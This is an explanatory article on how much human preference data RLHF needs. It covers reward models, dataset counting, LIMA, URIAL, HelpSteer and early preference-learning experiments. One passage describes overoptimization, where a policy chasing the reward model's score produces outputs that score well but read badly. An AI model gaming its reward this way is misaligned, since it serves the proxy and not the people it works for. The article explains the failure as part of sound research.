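# How much human preference data RLHF needs, and how the breadth of the task changes the answer

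## Preference data: what it is and how it is counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, today mostly language models, on people's judgements of which output is better. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found no consensus on the right size for a preference dataset. Many hold between about 10,000 and 300,000 examples, but Meta used 2.9 million to train the reward models for its Llama 2 language models.

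RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games, moved on to summarizing text, and became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that Lambert still updates, now treats it as one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. A newer part of post-training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. Human judgements remain the tool for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or tact. Most people can say which of two answers is more tactful, even though nobody can write down a formula for tact.

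### How the training works

Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text. They usually fine-tune it first on demonstrations, which are answers that people wrote or chose for the model to imitate. RLHF proper then has four steps:

1. The model generates two or more outputs for the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better output. This judgement is a comparison, the basic unit of preference data.
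3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single score.
4. The developer trains the original model, now called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

People supply labels only at step 2. The textbook version of the recipe is InstructGPT, a long-superseded OpenAI system built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its last step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A reward model therefore has to generalize from a limited number of comparisons to outputs that no rater saw. The number of comparisons needed depends largely on how well it generalizes.

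It never holds perfectly. If the policy chases the score hard enough, it ends up with outputs that score well and read badly, a failure known as overoptimization. Developers guard against this by subtracting a penalty from the score:

training reward = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y to prompt x, π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities of that output under the policy and under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An output that has become ten times as likely as at the start receives a penalty of 2.3β, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers call a fixed limit on this divergence a KL budget.

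*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used such a penalty for summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues applied one at every token, the word or word fragment a model produces at each step. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) showed that a policy allowed to move further from its starting point earned a higher reward but wrote less natural text. The penalty also affects how much data the reward model needs. A policy that must stay near its starting point keeps producing outputs much like those the raters judged, so the reward model has to score a narrower range of outputs accurately.

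Developers can collect all their comparisons before training the policy, or keep collecting them from the policy as it changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these offline and online RLHF. Offline comparisons of the starting model's outputs give the reward model no direct evidence about the better outputs the policy may later produce. Lambert adds that comparisons of outputs from a closely related model are better for training than comparisons from a pool of other models, so a large public dataset may be less useful to a given developer than its size suggests.

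Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO).

### From choices to scores

A rater gives a choice, and the reward model has to give a number. Most developers connect them with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depend only on the difference between their scores:

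P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Since raters compare outputs for the same prompt, their choices don't directly show whether a good poem should score higher than a good proof.

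To fit the scores, the developer minimizes a loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the first answer, which has the higher score, and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. Training then shifts the scores to reduce the loss. The size of the push on the score difference equals one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, so it is 0.27 if the rater picks the first answer and 0.73 if the rater picks the second. If the scores are already four points apart, picking the higher-scored answer gives a push of only 0.02. One comparison can therefore affect the reward model many times more than another that cost the same to collect.

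This loss also ignores how strongly the rater felt. Many labelling interfaces offer a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary choice before training. Meta added a margin to the loss for stronger preferences in Llama 2, but according to Lambert, it removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

### Why dataset sizes are hard to compare

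A reported size of 30,000 may refer to prompts, comparisons or whole rankings. These counts differ widely for InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank between four and nine outputs for a prompt, which is quicker than judging every pair separately. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

| InstructGPT training data | Number | What people supplied |
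|---|---|---|
| Prompts with demonstrations | 12,725 | An answer to imitate |
| Prompts with ranked outputs | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine outputs |
| Pairs within those rankings | Between about 200,000 and 1.2 million | Nothing further; the pairs follow from the rankings |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,144 | No labels |

The range for pairs comes from multiplying 33,207 prompts by 6 and by 36. The paper puts the number of pairs at an order of magnitude above the number of prompts. A writer can therefore accurately describe this dataset as 33,000 items or several hundred thousand, depending on whether they count prompts or pairs.

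The number of pairs overstates the evidence, because the pairs are not independent. In a ranking of nine outputs, the eight pairs of adjacent outputs determine the other 28. All 36 also share one prompt and one rater, so a rater who misreads the prompt can spoil the whole set. When OpenAI's team shuffled all the pairs together as if each were a separate data point, the reward model overfitted (it fitted the quirks of its training data at the expense of new cases) in a single pass. They then kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged the loss over them, and accuracy on new comparisons improved. The effective amount of evidence lies between the number of prompts and the number of pairs, but those two counts are not enough to work out where.

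*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses one choice per prompt, so its 200,000 labels cover 200,000 different prompts, about six times as many as InstructGPT's rankings cover. A large reward model trained on real human feedback simulated these choices. Labels from a model are AI feedback and should be counted separately from human comparisons, even when the data files look identical.

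Other formats also make the count ambiguous. Some datasets start as ratings of single outputs, and developers later build comparisons by pairing the top-rated output with a lower-rated one. A conversation in which the rater chooses a reply at every turn can count as one conversation or as many training prompts. If five people judge each of 1,000 pairs, the dataset has 1,000 pairs but 5,000 judgements. The number of raters matters separately. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, and a million more comparisons from the same contractors would still record only their preferences.

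Developers also do not train on everything they collect. OpenAI held back a further 17,887 ranked prompts to validate the reward model. Lambert describes commercial labelling contracts in which the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The mix of human and AI labels used for the latest models is, he adds, unknown. Most of the detailed public counts therefore describe older systems.

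Demonstrations need to be counted separately from comparisons. A demonstration is a single answer that the model learns to reproduce token by token, while a comparison shows the model which kind of answer to favor and which to avoid. The preferred answer in a comparison may be wrong, as long as the rejected one is worse. Evidence that a thousand demonstrations can turn a raw model into a passable assistant therefore doesn't establish how many comparisons a reward model needs. Several apparent contradictions in this debate come from setting a count of demonstrations against a count of comparisons.

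### What "enough" can mean

In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. The definition doesn't specify which error to measure or where to set the threshold. People who work on RLHF make these choices differently, which changes how much data they need.

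One common measure is reward-model accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the output the rater chose. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on raters whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% on other raters, while the raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and each rater independently picked the better output with probability 0.84, two raters would agree about 73% of the time, and a flawless reward model would match any one of them only 84% of the time. Past some point, more comparisons cannot raise accuracy because the remaining errors come from disagreement among people. Accuracy also depends on the test. Shen and colleagues found that more data raised accuracy on comparisons like those in the training set but often did not raise it on a wider benchmark.

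Win rate measures the finished policy. It is the share of prompts on which raters prefer the policy's output to another model's, so it depends on which model is used for comparison. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 on 85% of prompts, but on only 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. A model can also have a high win rate and still fail badly on a few requests.

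For safety, a developer may care more about how often the model invents facts, gives dangerous advice or insults a group of people, and whether that failure rate falls below some limit. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. It showed no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias, even though the same preference data went with a large gain in win rate.

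Low failure rates also take many samples to confirm. If testers see no failures in 3,000 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Ouyang and colleagues could not show a significant difference between models for several kinds of harmful content because these appeared too rarely in their data.

### Three kinds of breadth

The breadth of a task can also change how much preference data is needed. Breadth includes several things, most visibly the variety of prompts. The 2020 summarization work dealt with one kind of request. In InstructGPT's preference data, summarization made up 4.2% of prompts, alongside open-ended generation (45.6%), open question answering (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%) and half a dozen other uses.

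A task can also be broad because raters judge answers by several standards, even when the prompts are all alike. Raters may have to weigh whether an answer is helpful, true and harmless, and these standards can conflict. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a rater who followed both instructions could label the same pair in opposite ways.

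The people a model serves have varied preferences, but the standard reward model gives each output one score for everybody. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the method's presumptions that one model can represent many users' preferences by aggregating them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) objects that pooling labels from diverse sources is an opaque or flawed way of combining preferences. Collecting more data does not resolve the disagreement. If half the population prefers answer A and the other half prefers B, the best-fitting scores for the two are equal, even after a million more comparisons.

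A broad task is not necessarily hard. Politeness applies to almost every prompt, yet most raters recognize it at a glance, whereas checking a long mathematical proof is a narrow task that few raters can do. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* shows a milder contrast between two narrow tasks. Its models learned to continue text in a given style, such as a positive tone, from very little data, while its summarization models mostly learned to copy sentences from the source. Breadth increases the number of separate things the comparisons must cover. Difficulty makes each judgement less reliable or more expensive, and may call for better raters rather than more labels.

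### Four answers

Researchers hold four main views on how much preference data RLHF needs. Some think a small, well-chosen set is enough, because the model acquired its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and feedback only has to bring out the right way to use them. Others think a broader task needs more comparisons, because new kinds of prompts, standards and people bring preferences that the existing labels do not reveal. Advocates of AI feedback think AI judges can supply most of the labels, while people write the principles and check the results. Researchers who work on active exploration argue that choosing comparisons well reduces the number needed, because many of the labels developers now pay for only confirm what the reward model already predicts.

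## The view that a small, well-chosen set is enough

Advocates of small datasets point out that pretraining already teaches a language model facts, grammar, some mathematics and some programming. It also teaches the model many writing styles, from forum arguments to exam papers to patient explanations, so a model that hasn't been fine-tuned may respond to a question by answering it, repeating it or adding more questions. On this view, post-training only has to select the style of a helpful assistant, which takes far fewer examples than teaching the model something new.

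A small set can be enough because each well-chosen comparison can rule out half of the remaining possible answers. Suppose a model can answer in 1,024 ways and only one of them is right. Because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, identifying the right answer takes 10 bits of information. A comparison has two possible results, so it supplies at most one bit, and ten perfect comparisons could identify it. If raters pick the better output with probability 0.84, each comparison supplies at most about 0.37 bits, and the minimum rises to about 27 comparisons.

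The illustration assumes that the right manner is already among the 1,024, that it suits every prompt, and that each comparison splits the remaining candidates in half. If 50 kinds of request each need their own choice from 1,024 manners, the total is 500 bits. If the model cannot do long division in any of the manners, choosing among them will not help. Most of the evidence for and against this view concerns whether these assumptions hold.

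### LIMA and its 1,000 demonstrations

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. Under this hypothesis, alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

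LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, fine-tuned on exactly 1,000 demonstrations. Its training used no comparisons, reward model or reinforcement learning, so its results are evidence about demonstrations only.

Four hundred of the demonstrations came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Another 200 came from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Zhou and colleagues wrote the other 200 in a uniform tone. On Stack Exchange, they spread the sample across 174 sites, took highly rated questions, and kept the top answer only if its score was at least 10. They then removed answers that were too short or too long, used the first person, or referred to other answers.

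The figure of 1,000 examples doesn't include much of the human judgement used to select them. The 400 Stack Exchange answers each had a score of at least 10, which requires at least 10 upvotes, so together they received at least 4,000 votes. A demonstration also carries far more information than a comparison. LIMA's examples contain about 750,000 tokens, including the prompts. If each token gave the model only a tenth of a bit it could not have predicted, the total would be 75,000 bits, whereas 1,000 comparisons supply at most 1,000 bits.

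Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so raters preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-generated demonstrations. The comparisons used models from April 2023, which developers have since replaced.

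Zhou and colleagues then varied the data, using a smaller 7-billion-parameter model and asking ChatGPT to grade helpfulness from 1 to 6:

- Filtering for quality helped. A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers.
- Varied prompts helped too. The Stack Exchange data gave better results than 2,000 wikiHow articles, all of which answer "how to" questions, although the two sources also differ in other ways.
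- Quantity alone did not help. Up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples left the score roughly where it was.

These results support small datasets only if the prompts are varied. LIMA, for example, had no conversations in its training data, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained it again, failed replies fell from 15 out of 42 to 1 out of 46. They took this as a sign that the model already had the ability, and 30 examples do seem too few to teach conversation from scratch. But someone first had to notice that the original 1,000 examples lacked conversations.

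The LIMA paper also acknowledges that writing its training examples takes a lot of mental effort, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample from the model could produce a poor answer. With 13 safety examples in its training data, LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

### Getting similar behavior from a prompt

If post-training only selects a manner of answering, a good prompt should select it without any training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a method called URIAL, which puts three worked examples and some general instructions, about 1,000 tokens in all, before every question to an untuned model. The example answers began by acknowledging the question, then gave the answer as a list and ended with a friendly summary.

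OpenAI models graded the answers to 1,000 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. Untuned Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with the URIAL prompt, while its developer's fine-tuned version scored 4.44. Untuned Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with the prompt, and Meta's RLHF version scored 4.67. With the weaker Llama-2-7B, the RLHF version scored higher, at 4.47 against 4.33 for the prompted model. Results on coding and mathematics remained weak, and Lin and colleagues did not recommend replacing fine-tuning with prompts in every case.

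To see which words tuning changes, they also took answers from a tuned model and checked which token the untuned version would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding words. The untuned model's first choice was the same token in 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among the untuned model's top three choices in 92.2%. The largest differences were in words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and few were in words that stated facts.

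This is good evidence that the facts come from pretraining, but it understates the effect of tuning. The untuned model continues from text that the tuned model has already written, so it never has to start or steer the answer itself. The percentages also weight every token equally, although a single "cannot" may turn help into a refusal.

Later tests were less favorable. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran URIAL on newer models as well, using MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10. Llama-3-8B scored 5.75 with the prompt, while Meta's tuned version scored 7.86. Untuned GPT-4 scored 6.50, while the released version scored 8.99. Much of the gap came from the second turn, where untuned GPT-4 scored 5.04, down from 7.96 on the first.

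URIAL's examples contained no follow-up questions, which explains part of that drop. With two-turn examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding ordinary examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30. The examples explain only part of URIAL's success. With the same sampling settings, an untuned Mistral model scored 6.61 on first turns without examples and 7.00 with three.

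Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, from as few as 3 to as many as 4,000. With high-quality data, the two methods scored almost equally on first turns, but fine-tuning did clearly better on second turns. An untuned model can therefore produce a good single answer with very little help, but it needs more to keep up the quality through a conversation.

### Small sets of human judgements

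LIMA and URIAL rely on demonstrations. NVIDIA has published small datasets of human judgments of different answers, which are a closer test of how much preference data RLHF needs.

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Annotators rated every answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. The researchers then treated the more helpful answer in each pair as the winner and dropped ties, which left 7,221 training comparisons.

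Llama 3 70B trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8% accuracy as a reward model on RewardBench, a test set of nearly 3,000 pairs. The same model reached 79.1% when trained on Open Assistant, an older dataset from volunteers, and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which is about ten times the size of HelpSteer2. A larger NVIDIA model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 92.0%, the top score in June 2024.

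That strongly supports quality over quantity, although HelpSteer2's answers also came from newer models, so careful labelling is not the only difference. The labelling took a lot of work. About 1,000 annotators took part, and the 21,362 answers received an average of 3.41 ratings each, or about 73,000 in total. NVIDIA and its labelling vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward model to train policies. On every measure they reported, at least one of these policies matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, whose training used about 10 million examples. But the small preference set supplied only part of this quality, because the policies had first learned from 100,000 demonstration conversations, mostly written by already-tuned models. Training on those demonstrations alone brought the MT-Bench score to 7.96. The best method using the reward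 model raised it to 8.28, compared with 8.16 for Meta's model. When the policies started from weaker demonstrations, training with the reward model raised the score from 6.75 to 7.44.

In a follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to directly compare each pair in the same data. They removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these comparisons reached 91.5% on RewardBench, and a model that combined them with the earlier helpfulness ratings reached 94.1%.

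The starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, matters a great deal here. Meta had already put it through a large post-training program, and it scored 84.0% as a judge without any of the new data. In early experiments, it made a better starting point than the untuned version. The 7,118 comparisons improved it further, but that count excludes whatever data Meta had used.

| Dataset | Size | Coverage | Best reward-model score reported |
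|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,681 prompts, each with two rated answers | Mostly general requests in English, with code filtered out | 92.0% on RewardBench |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 comparisons | The same | 94.1% on RewardBench |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 comparisons, including ties | General requests, science, code and 13 languages besides English | 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench |

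The scores in the last row come from harder tests. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) stopped using RewardBench because the best models scored above 95% and some of its questions revealed the right answer. In some mathematics pairs, for example, the right answer was in a box and the wrong one followed a heading. On RM-Bench, one of the harder tests, the previous best model scored only about 70%. The high scores of the 2024 datasets may therefore be partly due to an easy test.

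The dataset also grew to more than four times its previous size, counting ties in both versions. To cover science, programming and other languages, its makers recruited people with relevant degrees, software engineers and fluent speakers. 40,000 is still small compared with the millions of comparisons in Llama 2, but the team that had shown what 10,000 prompts could do chose to collect many more when it wanted a broader dataset.

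### Style, reasoning and new facts

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA's evaluation mainly rewarded a chatbot's style. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of demonstrations, from 100 up to as many as 10,000, and used tests with objective answers. Performance in mathematics, coding and multistep question answering kept rising, and it followed a power law:

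P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the score on the task, D is the number of demonstrations, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this rule, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, which is about 1.15 if b is 5. The rule must eventually fail because a score cannot exceed 100%, but the curves had not flattened where the hypothesis suggested they should.

Their most revealing experiment trained two copies of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each, one on LIMA's demonstrations and the other on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a standard test of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it picked the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. A model can therefore win most comparisons while getting most of the problems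 wrong, which weakens the evidence from LIMA's own evaluation and from similar tests that use a model as judge.

Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by cause. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts for style, while errors in reasoning kept falling as the dataset grew.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) supports the same division. It found that minimal demonstrations of form were enough to teach a one-billion-parameter model how to lay out its answers, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. When a program can check the answers, improving a model's reasoning takes more training but not necessarily more preference data.

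The hypothesis also implies that post-training adds little knowledge. To test that, Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on the events raised the untuned model's accuracy on direct questions from 8% to 65%. The fine-tuned model scored only 37% on questions that needed one more step, such as naming the father of the artist with the year's most-streamed song. A copy first trained on multistep reasoning scored 81% on the direct questions and 55% on those that needed the extra step.

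Post-training can therefore add facts, which contradicts the strictest version of the hypothesis. The result is weaker evidence on whether small datasets are enough, because the model trained on the direct questions themselves, so its scores on them partly measure memorization, and each event needed its own example. All these experiments also used demonstrations, and Raghavendra and colleagues left the effect of more data on RLHF to future work.

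### Attempts to define the hypothesis

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) measures superficial knowledge as the share of a tuned model's improvement that one can reproduce by changing only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into words. By this measure, a large part of alignment is superficial, and the rest involves reasoning and the use of context.

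Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a more general definition:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use model θ

The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of changes to the model's weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program with the pretrained model but would need a very long one without it. One can compare URIAL's prompt with LIMA's demonstrations by measuring both in bits.

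The programs were short. Untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B, an open model from 2025, to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Gains in translation and instruction following also took little information compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer the new definition as a reply to the earlier objections. Raghavendra and colleagues, like Lambert, had taken the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a few examples. Under this definition, a task can need little information for a good score and much more for the best possible one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject the last-layer test, because changing only that layer produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives.

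The reply succeeds for the hypothesis as they define it, but a developer can't use it to decide how much data to collect. They count only the length of the finished program, not the data and search used to find it. If someone trains a small set of weight changes on an entire dataset, only the weight changes count. A six-digit code is also short, but finding it by trial and error can take a million attempts. Their figures are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. They also don't set a threshold for how short a program must be to count as superficial.

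Their comparison of models before and after post-training helps explain the HelpSteer results. Untuned Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. The post-training data included training examples for this test, which may account for part of the difference. Still, a post-trained model needs much less additional information, and the 7,118 comparisons improved a model of this kind.

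### The version that survives

The claim that a small, well-chosen set is enough is well supported for the style of answers. A capable pretrained model can learn an assistant's style from between three and a thousand demonstrations, as long as they cover the kinds of conversation it will be used for. OpenAI's 2019 experiments on text style, which used about 5,000 comparisons, also support the claim.

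About 10,000 carefully checked preference pairs were enough to train one of the best reward models of 2024 for general requests in English. HelpSteer2's reward model reached 88.8% starting from an untuned Llama 3, so the result did not depend entirely on Meta's earlier tuning. However, none of these experiments turned an untuned model into a broadly capable assistant using only a few thousand comparisons. LIMA used demonstrations instead, and the HelpSteer2 policies also used 100,000 demonstration conversations.

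The stronger claim, that a small set can complete all of post-training, fails for mathematics, code and new facts. Even a model that acquired every relevant skill in pretraining may need many examples to use those skills reliably. A small dataset also works only if its makers know in advance what it has to cover. Zhou and colleagues could use 30 dialogues to fix LIMA's conversations because they had tested the model in conversation and seen it fail.

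## The view that a broader task needs more comparisons

A reward model learns from the outputs that raters compare, and comparisons between poems may teach it little about contract summaries. On this view, every new kind of request brings some preferences of its own, so somebody has to label examples of it. A simple sum shows what the argument depends on:

N = s + K × n

N is the total number of comparisons, K is the number of kinds of request, and n is the number of comparisons each kind needs for its own preferences. The number needed for preferences that all kinds share, such as a liking for clear sentences, is s. If 20 kinds share nothing and each needs 5,000 comparisons, the total is 100,000. If the shared preferences need 5,000 comparisons and each kind needs only 200 more, the total is 9,000.

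Rare requests can raise the total further. If a developer labels prompts in the same proportions as users send them, a type of request that makes up 2% of prompts gets one comparison in every 50. Collecting 1,000 comparisons of that type then takes 50,000 in total, unless the developer seeks out more of them. Adding standards for judging responses can also raise the total. A chatbot that has to be both helpful and harmless needs some comparisons in which raters favor a helpful answer and others in which they favor a refusal.

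Published dataset sizes appear to support this view. They rose from about 900 judgements for a simulated backflip in 2017 to 1.4 million comparisons for a general chatbot in 2023.

### Separate labels for each behavior

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents in a robot simulator and in Atari games, using human judgements in place of the score. A rater watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one with the better behavior. The reward model learned from these choices while the agent kept practising, so later clips showed its newer attempts. The number of judgements depended on the behavior:

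- 700 for each of eight standard robot tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart
- 5,500 for each of seven Atari games
- 900 to make a simulated robot do backflips
- 800 to make another robot move forward on one leg
- About 1,300 to make a car in the racing game Enduro keep level with the cars around it

Every behavior had its own reward model and its own labels, so s in the sum above was zero. The eight robot tasks and seven games together took about 44,000 judgements. The agents also started with random behavior, whereas a language model can already write when RLHF begins. These experiments show how many labels a broader task needs when a system reuses nothing, which is when it needs the most.

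Raters needed three to five seconds to judge a typical pair of clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

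The difference between 700 judgements and 5,500 has little to do with breadth, because each game is a single task. The robot tasks had simple goals that a short formula using positions and speeds could express. In the Atari games, the reward model had to learn what mattered from the images on the screen.

These numbers were not the minimum for each task either. To test other amounts, Christiano and colleagues replaced the raters with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, training on 700 of these simulated labels worked nearly as well as training on the true score, and training on 1,400 worked slightly better than the true score. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 labels were enough to match it or come close. In Breakout and Space Invaders, training on simulated labels never matched it.

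In most of the games, the agent did about as well with 5,500 human labels as with 5,500 simulated ones, or slightly worse, and often about as well as with 3,300 simulated labels. With human labels, it failed to get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. If so, showing raters more of the same clips might not have helped. In Enduro, the agent did better with human labels than when the same type of algorithm trained it on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car.

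### One method on two kinds of task

OpenAI's 2019 language experiments offer a closer comparison. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied one method and one model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, to two style tasks and two summarization tasks. Raters saw four outputs for each prompt and picked the best. Each choice ranks the winner above three other outputs, so 5,000 choices contain 15,000 comparisons, although these are not independent. The published label counts also include repeats because OpenAI sent 5% of the questions to five raters each, so 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 different questions.

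In the style tasks, the model wrote 24-token continuations of short book excerpts. Raters chose the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After training on 5,000 choices, the model beat the original GPT-2 on 88% of excerpts for positive style and 86% for descriptive style.

Collecting more labels made no clear difference. Against a model trained on 20,000 labels, this model won 48% of the time on positive style and 47% on descriptive style. Models trained on 10,000 labels performed about as well. Performance fell only with fewer than 5,000 labels, and OpenAI considered 2,500 enough for good results on positive style.

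These tasks needed few labels partly because GPT-2 had already learned to recognize the styles. Earlier research had found that such models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. Another reason is that OpenAI relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, so raters had to judge only their style.

Even a style task can need more data if the goal is much harder than beating the original model. In a simulated version, a classifier replaced the raters and scored how positive each text was. A smaller model, with 124 million parameters, needed between 20,000 and 60,000 of these simulated choices to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score.

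OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels for each task. It collected these labels online, from the policy as it changed, and trained another model on 60,000 labels collected offline. The model with online labels beat the offline one on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles in the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. In the style tasks, online and offline labels worked equally well.

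More labels did not consistently produce better summaries:

- On Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 15,000 on 79% of posts, but it beat the one with 30,000 on only 40%.
- On news articles, it beat the model with 30,000 labels on 62% of articles, but it beat the one with 15,000 on only 47%.

OpenAI also used ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The average score on Reddit rose from 10.1 with 15,000 labels to 11.0 with 30,000 and 11.2 with 60,000. But on news articles, the model with 15,000 labels scored highest, at 29.6, while the model with 60,000 scored 28.7.

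Variation between training runs is a more likely cause of these reversals than the choice of articles. Each comparison of two models used 1,024 articles, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, far less than the gap between 40% and 50%. OpenAI noted that results vary considerably between runs and that repeating runs with human raters is expensive. With so few runs, nobody can separate the effect of the extra labels from chance differences between runs.

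In its blog post about this research, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI nevertheless said that summarization "required 60k human labels" and that the style tasks required only 5,000. The experiments do not show that summarization needed that many. On news articles, raters slightly preferred the model trained with a quarter as many labels, and on Reddit posts they preferred the one trained with half as many.

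Even 60,000 labels were not really sufficient. The model trained on them copied 71% of its sentences straight from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters still preferred the result of just copying the first three sentences, which needs no labels, on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

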